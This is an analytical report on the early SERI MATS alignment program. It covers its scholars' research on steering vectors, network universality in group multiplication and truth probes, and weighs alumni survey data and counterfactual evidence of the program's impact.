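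Early in the project, Turner recorded a 60% chance that such edits could quickly remove or change a language model's values. On 4 March 2023 he lowered this to 35%, because several other vectors had failed in the maze. Five days later he raised it to 65%, citing new results and related work. After Anthropic released "Golden Gate Claude", a 2024 demonstration in which an edited model kept talking about the Golden Gate Bridge, Turner claimed credit for his original forecast. He deserves some, since he made it after seeing the cheese vector work in only a few mazes, but getting a model to talk about a bridge is much easier than changing its values.

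The first results for GPT-2-XL, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, appeared on 13 May 2023. Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) called the method Activation Addition in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*. To make a vector, they ran the model on two short prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", and subtracted the second prompt's activations from the first's at one layer. They multiplied the difference by a chosen strength and added it to the model's activations as it processed a new prompt. Given the prompt "I hate you because", the edited model produced text calling the reader beautiful.

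Adding a vector made from the word "weddings" at the best layer made GPT-2-XL mention weddings more than 90% of the time, compared with about 2% without it. Later tests used two larger models, OPT and LLaMA-3. In the table, a higher disfluency score means less natural text, as measured by another language model.

| Test | Model | Result without steering | Result with steering | Disfluency without and with steering |
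|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity of the text (lower is better) | OPT | 0.134 | 0.112 | 8.9, 13.8 |
| Toxicity of the text (lower is better) | LLaMA-3 | 0.114 | 0.108 | 6.3, 6.7 |
| Positive film reviews continued negatively | OPT | 17.5% | 43.2% | 9.0, 24.2 |
| Positive film reviews continued negatively | LLaMA-3 | 13.8% | 26.8% | 5.8, 8.6 |
| Negative film reviews continued positively | OPT | 44.5% | 56.4% | 9.4, 21.0 |
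| Negative film reviews continued positively | LLaMA-3 | 41.7% | 66.9% | 6.1, 15.2 |

Steering clearly changes what a model writes, but it reduces toxicity only slightly, and the larger changes in sentiment make the text noticeably less natural. Turner and colleagues reported that steering hardly affected general knowledge, but they tested this with the wedding vector and did not examine reasoning.

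They also argued that steering could achieve things that prompting could not. In their toxicity test, prompting OPT raised its toxicity score from 0.134 to 0.200. But OPT had not been trained to follow instructions, and prompting would probably work much better with a modern assistant, which weakens their claim.

#### How much came from the program

Mini was the only author to list MATS as an affiliation. He supported the team's infrastructure and ran experiments on several models, while Turner led the work and found many of the vectors. The scholars' largest contribution was therefore to the maze study. Other researchers had published steering vectors for language models in 2022, finding each one by optimisation, and another group independently developed a method close to Turner's. Someone would probably have developed the same method without SERI MATS, though perhaps a little later.

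Researchers soon changed how they made the vectors. A vector made from two prompts can pick up accidental differences between them, such as how common the words are. *A Causal Explainable Guardrails for Large Language Models* (2024) describes a later method that averages activations over a set of examples and subtracts the average for the training data. With this method, researchers also don't need to think of an opposite for the behaviour they want. *Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (February 2026) cites Activation Addition alongside work on following instructions, adjusting vectors to the input, and avoiding side effects.

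Later work also questioned the assumption that a concept is a single direction. *Steering Along Manifolds to Control Neural Networks*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that adding a fixed vector works when a concept lies on a straight line inside the model, and looks for methods that work when it doesn't. Suppose a model arranges the hours in a circle, as on a clock face. Moving from three o'clock to four is then the opposite direction from moving from nine to ten, so no single vector can mean "an hour later".

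### How networks combine shuffles

Neel Nanda and others had found that neural networks arrange numbers in circles when they learn clock arithmetic. Bilal Chughtai, a scholar whom Nanda supervised, investigated whether networks solve a much wider range of problems in a similar way. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) thank "SERI MATS 2.1" for supporting the project. This was probably the second cohort's extension, because MATS's page *Jesse Hoogland* uses "3.0 and 3.1" for two parts of the third cohort's program. If so, the work started in autumn 2022, before the third cohort arrived.

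The project grew out of a conversation at a party. Sam Marks, who was there, contributed the main idea for the algorithm, and Nanda developed the full version. Chughtai wrote the code, ran every experiment and wrote the paper.

The project investigated whether different networks learn the same solution to the same task, a property researchers call universality. If they do, understanding a small network teaches researchers something about many others. Researchers may have to start again with every new model if each network finds its own solution, and would then need automated tools to keep up.

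#### The task and the proposed algorithm

Chughtai trained networks on mathematical groups. A group is a set of operations in which doing one after another always gives an operation in the set, every operation can be undone by one in the set, and one operation does nothing. For example, the 120 ways to shuffle five cards form a group. Given two shuffles, *a* and *b*, the network had to identify the single shuffle *ab* with the same effect as doing both.

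Mathematicians can represent each member of a group by a matrix, chosen so that multiplying matrices corresponds to combining members. Chughtai and colleagues proposed that the network uses this fact in three steps:

1. It converts *a* and *b* into matrices.
2. It multiplies them to get the matrix for *ab*.
3. For each possible answer *c*, it multiplies by the matrix that undoes *c*, and adds up the numbers on the diagonal of the result. This sum is called the trace.

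If *c* is the right answer, multiplying *ab* by the inverse of *c* gives the identity matrix, which has the largest possible trace. The right answer therefore gets the highest score, and the network outputs it.

A twelve-hour clock gives a simpler example. Each hour is a rotation by 30 degrees, and an answer's score is the trace of the rotation between it and the correct answer, which is twice the cosine of the angle. Five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock, so the answer 2 leaves no rotation and scores 2. The answer 3 is wrong by 30 degrees and scores 1.73, which is almost as high. A network can separate them by also using a version in which each hour is a rotation by 150 degrees. The right answer again scores 2, but the answer 3 scores −1.73. Adding the two scores gives the right answer 4, and no other answer gets more than 2.

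#### How far the networks agreed

Chughtai and colleagues studied one network in detail. It appeared to use two of the six useful sets of matrices for five cards. One, called "sign", records whether a shuffle takes an odd or even number of swaps. The other, called "standard", uses four-by-four matrices that distinguish every shuffle. Together, the two sets accounted for 84.8% of the variation in the network's scores.

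Removing the standard part from the network's 128 neurons raised the loss from about 0.000002 to 7.55, which is worse than random guessing. Replacing the neurons' activity with the exact matrices reduced the loss by 70%. The proposed algorithm therefore seemed to describe what the network computed, apart from some noise.

They then trained networks of two designs on seven groups, with four random starting points, or seeds, for each. The algorithm fitted all the networks. But when they trained 50 networks on five-card shuffles, the seeds led to different sets of matrices. Networks most often learned two sets, usually sign and standard, but some learned more, and none of the 50 learned the six-dimensional set. The order in which they learned the sets also varied, although sign consistently came first.

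They called this evidence for "weak" universality, meaning that the networks share a method but not its details. A researcher who examined only one network would have missed much of what the others learned. They acknowledged that studying small networks doing algebra might reveal little about large models doing practical tasks.

#### A different explanation of the same networks

In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) reproduced the experiments for five and six cards and found a different algorithm. They argued that the neurons track cosets, which in the most important case are sets of shuffles that put a given card in a given place.

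Suppose a network must compute whether card 1 ends up in position 5 after two shuffles. The first shuffle moves card 1 to some position, and the second moves the card from some position to position 5. Card 1 ends up there only if these two positions match. To check this, a neuron can give the five positions the values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4 and subtract one position's value from the other's. The result is zero only if the positions match. This type of neuron outputs zero when its total is negative, so the network needs a second neuron with the signs reversed. Repeating the check for every card and position identifies the combined shuffle.

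Researchers got such different answers from the same kind of network partly because the two algorithms can produce the same scores. Suppose a network tracks the cards and scores each possible answer by how many of them it puts in the right place. The right answer scores five, and no other scores more than three. Each count is exactly one more than the trace that Chughtai and colleagues would calculate with the standard matrices. Adding one to every score doesn't change which is highest, so someone who looks only at the scores can't tell the algorithms apart. Removing the standard part of the network would disable either algorithm.

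The activity of individual neurons is more informative. Stander and colleagues found that almost every neuron's inputs took only a few distinct values, which matched the cosets. Card tracking explains this pattern, but matrix multiplication gives no particular reason to expect it. Their explanation therefore seems to fit the neurons better, although the original describes the output well. They concluded that it was "incredibly difficult" to be confident about an interpretation even in such a simple setting.

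The wider question of universality also remained open. In 2023 other researchers reported that networks learned completely different circuits for clock arithmetic, which seemed to count against even the weak version. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) argues that these circuits are much more alike than they seemed, at least under certain conditions. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) uses approximate cosets to unify the earlier explanations and proposes that a common algorithm might cover all groups. This later work supports Chughtai's general conclusion but describes the common algorithm in terms closer to Stander's.

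Researchers have since started to prove how networks learn these solutions. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) analyses the training process and returns to the kind of matrices that Chughtai studied. The network is trained on every possible pair, which makes the analysis manageable but leaves out an interesting part of the original experiments, in which networks first memorised their training examples and only much later learned to answer new ones.

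### Looking for what a model knows

Other early scholars, who later founded Cadenza Labs, followed up on contrast-consistent search, a method by Burns and colleagues for detecting whether a language model internally represents a statement as true. The method doesn't need examples labeled true or false. Ryan Kidd had written about this kind of problem in the first cohort, when he asked how people could extract information that a model has but doesn't report.

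The method writes out a question twice, once with the answer "yes" and once with "no". It then trains a small program, called a probe, to turn the model's activations for each version into a probability that the version is true. One part of the training objective requires the two probabilities to add up to one. The other discourages the probe from giving 0.5 to both, which would meet that requirement without indicating which answer is true.

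Things other than truth can also satisfy these rules. Suppose each question about a film review also mentions whether a character called Alice thinks the review is positive. Alice agrees with exactly one of the two answers, so a probe that detects her opinion can be just as consistent and confident as one that detects the truth.

Burns and colleagues tried to remove a distraction, the difference between the words "yes" and "no". They subtracted the average activations for all the "yes" versions from each "yes" version, and did the same for "no". *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) points out that the most prominent difference left after this step may not be the one between true and false. The paper's method, cluster-norm, makes the adjustment separately within clusters of similar examples.

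One cluster might contain the questions where Alice likes the film, and another the questions where she doesn't. Within the first, she always agrees with "yes", so subtracting the averages removes her opinion along with the wording. The difference between true and false answers remains, because "yes" is correct for only some of these questions. This works only if the clusters separate the examples by the distraction. If they separated the examples by the right answer, the same adjustment would remove the truth.

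Even a probe that ignores Alice might find what a typical writer would believe instead of what the model itself has inferred. The two are the same on most test questions, so high accuracy can't show which one the probe has found. The method is least certain on questions that people can't answer themselves, which are the ones they would most like to use it for.

*Cluster-norm* appeared more than a year after the third cohort's research phase. It shows where this line of research led, but it isn't good evidence of what scholars could do in two months.

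### Why the program turned to experiments

In December 2021 the organisers described alignment theory as work without experiments. By autumn 2022 Chughtai was probably training networks, and the maze team began in early 2023. Better models, more skilled scholars or different mentors might explain the shift to experiments.

Little of the change can be due to better models. Langosco and colleagues had described their maze networks in 2021, GPT-2-XL dated from 2019, and Chughtai's networks were small enough for him to train dozens of them. The excitement over ChatGPT can't have started the change either, because the organisers had announced Nanda and Turner as mentors before OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022.

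New methods may have mattered more than new models. Turner said that earlier work on a "truth vector", probably the method Burns and colleagues published in December 2022, had inspired the cheese vector. The maze team also borrowed a technique published that year when they swapped activations between mazes. Chughtai's analysis closely followed the one Nanda and others had just done for clock arithmetic. Scholars could adapt these working methods to new problems, which is much more realistic in a few months than inventing a method.

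The evidence about skills is mixed. Kidd and colleagues began to prefer applicants with postgraduate research experience in autumn 2022, too late to affect who joined the second cohort that summer. That cohort already included people who could run experiments. According to MATS, Dane Sherburn had completed a machine learning bootcamp at Redwood Research, an alignment organisation, before he joined. During the autumn he made a poster about training models to criticise their own arithmetic. Running experiments required skills like these, but the first cohort may have had them too. Nobody had asked those scholars to run experiments, although one of them had called for an experiment in a post.

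Mentors are the best-supported explanation for the experimental projects. The organisers wanted mentors to choose what beginners worked on, and mentors did so in the two main studies. Turner proposed the maze project, and Nanda supervised Chughtai's. *SERI ML Alignment Theory Scholars Program 2022* listed the mentors in April, and the list did not include Nanda or William Saunders, Sherburn's mentor at OpenAI. Experimental projects therefore appeared at about the same time as mentors who could supervise them.

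Adding new people was only part of the change. MATS lists OpenAI and EleutherAI, which both trained large language models, among the organisations that supplied mentors in summer 2022. The theorists were also becoming more interested in experiments. Wentworth had his third-cohort scholars spend a week on them, and Hubinger tried out his ideas about predictive models on GPT-3.5.

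## How far the results can be judged

The best evidence about what became of the early scholars is a survey that MATS ran in early and mid 2024. It covered the three early cohorts and the summer 2023 program, and 72 alumni (46%) responded. Their answers are fairly informative about where they went to work, less informative about the research they produced, and weak evidence of how much of this would have happened without MATS.

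### The 2024 survey

Of those who answered, 49% were working or interning on AI alignment or control. (Control means preventing AI systems from doing harm even if they have bad goals.) Another 29% were doing alignment research independently. MATS's main reported result, 78%, combines these two groups, but their positions were quite different because an independent researcher may depend on a series of short grants. One person had spent years applying for AI safety jobs and now found short-term grants too stressful.

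Of the respondents, 54% had applied for a job since MATS and got past the first round of interviews. Of those who gave details, 64% accepted an offer, which is at most 25 people. MATS didn't report how many had applied but failed in the first round. Asked how the program had helped with these applications, 49% mentioned better research or technical skills and 38% mentioned something they could show employers. Another 8% said the program hadn't contributed.

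Respondents valued peers and mentors more than any other part of the program, though mentors with very little time or less mentoring experience generally provided less value. Most respondents (63%) had met a research collaborator through MATS, while 15% had made none of the kinds of connection the survey covered.

MATS also asked whether the program had made any of these outcomes worse. Many people said no. Others described what they had given up:

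- Two thought they might have become better programmers or engineers without it.
- A PhD student had slightly damaged the relationship with their supervisor by leaving to work on something unrelated.
- Someone wished they had attended a year later, with better machine learning skills, and worried that having already taken part would count against them if they applied again.
- Another found that writing a research proposal and preparing a five-minute talk took quite a bit of time away from research.

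One person was slightly negative about the whole experience. They left feeling that they had no place in the AI safety community, and their interest had declined, though they didn't blame only MATS. MATS published a selection of these comments without saying how common each complaint was. People who felt this way may also have been less willing to fill in a MATS survey.

### What the missing answers could change

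The response rate implies about 157 alumni, so about 85 of them didn't answer.

About 56 respondents were doing alignment work. The share for all alumni depends on what the other 85 were doing:

| Share of non-respondents in alignment work | Share of all 157 alumni |
|---|---|
| None | 36% |
| Half | 63% |
| The same as respondents (78%) | 78% |
| All | 90% |

The lowest figure would require that everyone still in the field answered the survey, which is hard to believe because people with demanding research jobs often ignore surveys. The highest would require that everyone who had left the field answered, while 85 people still working in it didn't. That is even less likely, since people who have returned to unrelated careers have less reason to help MATS and may be harder to reach. The true share was therefore probably somewhat below 78%, though it could easily have been more than half.

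The results show much less about the first three cohorts alone, because MATS didn't break them down by program and 60 of the alumni, or about 38%, came from summer 2023. If people from every program were equally likely to answer, about 28 respondents came from summer 2023 and 44 from the earlier cohorts. The share of those earlier respondents doing alignment work would then be 70% (31 of 44) if 25 of the 28 from summer 2023 were doing it, and 89% (39 of 44) if only 17 were.

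Those calculations assume equal response rates. Without that assumption, the totals alone are compatible with any share from 0% to 100% for the first three cohorts. The careers of people like Treutlein and Hoogland rule out the lowest figures, but a list of well-known alumni isn't enough to estimate the share, because people who left the field are much harder to notice.

Timing also matters because most of the first cohort had finished about two years before the survey, whereas the summer 2023 scholars had finished less than a year before. The recent alumni had less time to find a job or publish a paper, but also less time to give up.

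### The alumni in capabilities work

MATS first reported that five respondents (7%) were working or interning on AI capabilities, then corrected this to one (1.4%). Two of the five had not completed the program before winter 2023–24, so they fell outside the survey. Two others qualified but did not answer until September 2024, after MATS had collected the data for its statistics.

Including those two late answers would make the share 3 out of 74, or 4.1%. MATS thought that would be misleading because it had also left out several other alumni who answered late. This is a reasonable objection to the 4.1% figure. But for someone worried that the program trains capabilities researchers, it matters more that at least three alumni of the first four programs chose this category, and that more than half of the alumni had not answered in time.

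One of the three worked at Anthropic on pretraining, the stage of training in which a language model acquires most of its general knowledge and abilities. Another described their job there as both alignment and pretraining. The third was at a start-up incubator, working on companies meant to improve AI safety, which many people wouldn't call capabilities work. Safety researchers at AI companies usually chose the alignment category, and some chose both alignment and capabilities. The figures therefore depend partly on how people classify their own jobs, and anyone who believes that safety teams mainly help AI companies build more powerful systems would get very different figures.

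### What alumni published

Sixty-eight percent of the respondents had published alignment research during or after MATS. The most common form was a LessWrong post, which 45% had written. Others had published conference and journal papers.

A LessWrong post can be anything from a short explanation of someone else's argument to months of original work. Both the first cohort's distillations and the long write-up of the maze experiments would count. The 68% shows that most respondents had finished and published something, which is useful for a beginner. It doesn't show how good the research was or whether anyone used it. One respondent wanted their results to "enrich and interact with other efforts", not just collect upvotes and be forgotten.

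MATS also reported that 78% of respondents said their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the program. (The figure for alignment work is also 78%, by coincidence.) Only 68% had published anything, so the question presumably applied to about 49 people, and 78% of them would be 38.

MATS didn't report separately how many of the 38 said their paper "probably" wouldn't exist without MATS and how many said "possibly". A person who answered "probably" is giving MATS most of the credit, but "possibly" is true of almost any paper started in the program. The answers are therefore fairly strong testimony if most people chose "probably", but hardly evidence at all if most chose "possibly".

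Even a firm judgment that a paper would probably not exist without SERI MATS applies only to that paper. A scholar who would not otherwise have written a particular paper with Hubinger might have written a different one with someone else, or spent the same months learning to program.

### What would have happened anyway

Kidd wanted applicants who already had research experience, knew the field and were strongly motivated to make a career in it. If most of them later work on alignment, that could be because the program trained them well or because they would have done so anyway.

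*Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (Thomas-Walters, 2026) examined what 17 programs had published about their results. Thomas-Walters is an evaluation specialist who was new to AI safety and had no stake in any of the programs. None of the 17 had published a comparison with rejected applicants or any other group. MATS was among the most open, and one of only two to give its survey's response rate, but it still relied on participants to judge its effect on them.

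She thought the most significant finding in the MATS survey was that 30% of alumni would have taken part without a stipend. She argued that people this motivated were the most likely to have entered alignment research on their own, so MATS might be reporting the results of good selection as the effect of its training.

This is a good reason to distrust the 78%, but the 30% who were willing to work unpaid can't be used to estimate how many would have succeeded alone. Someone might offer to work unpaid because they can't get a mentor anywhere else. The other 70% wanted at least some money, which fits the founders' belief that financial insecurity kept people out.

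She also raised a problem the survey couldn't have solved. When an alumnus takes a job, the field gains only if the employer wouldn't otherwise have hired someone equally good. This is a particular concern for the second cohort, because Kidd remembers few jobs being available in summer 2022. If ten good applicants compete for one job, helping one of them get it doesn't add a researcher. Alumni who create new jobs avoid this problem, so the organisations they founded matter a good deal.

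### Comparing scholars with near misses

The choice of comparison group can greatly change the program's estimated effect. Suppose, as an invented example, that 78 of 100 scholars go on to alignment work, compared with 20 of every 100 rejected applicants. The difference is 58 people. But many of the rejected applicants had little research experience, so the 100 who came closest to getting in are a fairer comparison. If 60 of them go into alignment work without the program, the difference is only 18.

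Thomas-Walters proposed a more careful version of this comparison, called regression discontinuity. If a program admits everyone who scores 70 or more on its application, people who scored 69 and 71 are probably about equally able. The program is then the likely cause of any sudden jump in later success at 70. Researchers could look up the applicants' jobs and publications without surveying anyone.

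The method works only if small differences in score mean very little. In support, Thomas-Walters cited a senior researcher's first impressions and later ratings of 60 junior AI safety researchers. The average rating hardly changed, but individual ratings changed a lot, with a standard deviation of 1.37 points on a ten-point scale. One of the two who did best had seemed below average at first.

This method would be hard to apply to the early cohorts. Mentors judged their own applicants in 2022, so there was no single score or cut-off. An average stream had three to five scholars, too few to compare with a handful of near misses. Some people MATS rejected for the summer may have got in that winter or later, which would make the program look less effective than it was. A simpler follow-up of the best rejected applicants from 2022 would still be useful, but there is no sign that anyone has done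 one.

People also disagree about whether near misses are the right group to study. Readers of *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* pointed out that one or two outstanding people may account for most of a program's impact, and a comparison at the cut-off doesn't measure the program's effect on them. Thomas-Walters replied that outstanding people are the most likely to have succeeded without help, so the program may make more difference to those who only just get in. Both points could be right. If MATS helped Hobbhahn start Apollo Research even six months earlier, that might be worth more than bringing several average researchers into the field.

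### Speeding people up

Kidd thinks these doubts rest on a misunderstanding of what MATS is for. Replying to Thomas-Walters, he wrote that its main goal was to "accelerate talent into AI safety careers as fast as possible", and that it deliberately chose the strongest applicants for this reason. He argued that these applicants would presumably have taken a full-time job at a leading safety organisation if they could have got one straight away, because a job pays better and carries more prestige.

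Kidd had made a similar case earlier, arguing that it takes a long time to produce a researcher and that many people drop out. He thought MATS scholars should be compared with junior researchers who get a grant, move to a research hub and hope "that a mentor responds to their emails". On this view, MATS would be valuable even if every scholar would eventually have become an alignment researcher without it.

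A training program can plausibly be useful by helping people start research careers earlier. If ten scholars each start a year early, the field gains as many years of research as it would from one person who would not otherwise have joined and who stays for a decade. Researchers are usually less productive in their early years, but those years may be worth more to someone who, like Kidd, expects very advanced AI within a few years.

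It also makes the survey harder to interpret. If a scholar started research in 2023 because of MATS but would otherwise have started in 2025, they would owe their research job to the program in 2024, but by 2026 they would have had one anyway. A survey in either year would not measure the two years they gained. To do that, MATS would need to know when comparable people who didn't attend got their first research jobs.

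The 2024 survey's closest figures on acceleration concern publications. 10% of alumni said MATS had brought a publication forward by more than six months, and another 14% said by one to six months. These shares are fairly small for a program whose main purpose is acceleration, but some alumni who thought their paper wouldn't otherwise exist may have seen no point in estimating a delay. Publication dates also don't show how much sooner someone became a capable researcher.

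The comparison Kidd suggests would also give different results for different cohorts. Grants were easy to get in the summer of 2022, so someone who missed out on the second cohort had a reasonable chance of funding for independent work, even if finding a mentor was difficult. By early 2023 grants were harder to get, so the third cohort had worse alternatives. MATS may therefore have made more difference to the third cohort even if its training was no better.

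### Apollo Research, Timaeus and Cadenza Labs

The strongest claims about the program's effect come from founders, and they differ more than MATS's lists of successful start-ups suggest.

The survey report quotes an unnamed respondent who said that Apollo Research "would counterfactually not exist without MATS". Kidd later identified him as Marius Hobbhahn, who attended in the third cohort and now runs Apollo, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour. In its call for summer 2026, MATS quotes him as saying that Apollo "almost certainly" wouldn't have happened otherwise. Hobbhahn is best placed to know how he came to start Apollo, and he has said this at least twice. But he doesn't explain in either statement what MATS provided, such as colleagues, advice or time to develop the idea. He has also become a MATS mentor and adviser, so he isn't a neutral witness.

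Jesse Hoogland, another member of the third cohort, was more cautious about Timaeus. He found it "very hard to say" how much the program had influenced it, and thought that something like its research agenda would probably have appeared anyway, but more than a year later. He was estimating how much MATS sped up the agenda, not the founding of the organisation. The agenda also had sources outside MATS, including decades of work in singular learning theory. According to a survey answer, however, probably neither of the two conferences that Hoogland helped to organise would have taken place without MATS.

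For Cadenza Labs, the answer was that "probably no version of this would have happened otherwise". The same words appear in the answer about the conferences, so they were apparently one of several options on the form. The conference answer also includes both "sped up outcome by <6 months" and "sped up outcome by >6 months", which can't both be true, so people evidently ticked these boxes quickly. The report doesn't give Cadenza's cohort, so its founders could have come from any of the first four programs. Their early research built on a method that Burns and colleagues had developed elsewhere, and other people could have continued that work even if Cadenza had not existed.

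All three statements may be honest and roughly right without showing that MATS deserves most of the credit. An organisation might need a training program, a funder and a second founder to exist, and each could then truthfully claim to have been essential. If all three counted the organisation as their own achievement, it would be counted three times.

Before joining MATS, Arun Jose had worked with a mentor at AI Safety Camp, and Dane Sherburn had completed a bootcamp at Redwood Research. Surveys by those programs could also have counted both of them as successes.

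### Has anyone else checked?

No independent evaluation of MATS seems to have been published. Kidd says that Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) has carried out several very detailed internal investigations of MATS's impact, but has never released them. Its later and larger grants to MATS suggest that it liked what it found. But outsiders can't see what it measured, and a funder choosing between grants doesn't necessarily need to know what would have happened to each scholar without MATS.

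AI Safety Camp did commission an outside assessment. Arb Research's *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp* used a survey and tracked participants' careers, and estimated that between 5% and 10% of them plausibly became AI safety researchers. This is much lower than MATS's 78%, but the camp is a short program meant to introduce people to the field, while MATS wants people who already know it. Arb also concluded that the camp's largest contribution was to produce researchers who wouldn't otherwise have joined the field, which Kidd considers less important for MATS.

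Kidd has agreed that an independent analysis by a capable team would be better than one by MATS or its funder, but he doubts that such a team would be easy to hire, because few people understand AI safety strategy well enough. One reader suggested admitting applicants at random. Kidd is reluctant to do this because mentors volunteer their time and want to choose whom they work with, and because the most important results take 6 to 18 months to appear. These are serious objections to a randomised trial, but, as Thomas-Walters pointed out, they don't apply to looking up what past applicants are doing now.

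### Figures from 2025 and 2026

MATS has since published newer totals in its calls for applicants. The first row below comes from its call in 2025, the second from its call for summer 2026, and the third from a call it circulated in mid-2026.

| Call | Participants so far | Alumni in AI safety or security | Alumni who co-founded start-ups | Papers | Citations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 450+ | 80% | 10% | 115+ | 5,200+ |
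| Summer 2026 | 446 | About 80% | Around 10% | 150+ | 7,400+ |
| Mid-2026 | 500+ | 80% | 10% | 200+ | 12,300+ |

In the first and third calls, the percentages cover only people who finished before 2025. The 80% is close to the earlier survey's 78%, but it covers a broader category that includes security. In 2024 MATS said it was researching where each alumnus worked, mostly from public information, because the survey was incomplete. If the 80% comes from that research and covers nearly everyone, it is much better evidence than the survey, and suggests that the people who didn't answer the survey were doing about as well as those who did. But MATS doesn't explain in the calls how it arrived at the figure.

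The share of founders counts people, so three alumni who start one company count as three founders. Citations build up over time, and a few well-known papers with senior co-authors could account for most of them.

None of these totals can be split by cohort. The first three cohorts had about 94 scholars, and 213 people had been through the program by June 2024, so early scholars make up less than half of the pre-2025 group. Later scholars also entered a larger field with more jobs.

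MATS did publish some results by cohort from another alumni survey, run in the third quarter of 2025 with 123 respondents. It warned that they were likely to be its more engaged and successful alumni. The table starts with summer 2023, which covers only ten people. Nine of them reported working at an AI safety organisation and eight at a leading AI company, so the categories must overlap. For the most recent group, the table lists all 18 people as working at leading AI companies and 94% at safety organisations, which is hard to believe unless MATS defined the first category very loosely.

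The table accounts for 106 of the 123 respondents, so at most 17 of them attended only the first three cohorts. MATS hasn't published this group's results separately.
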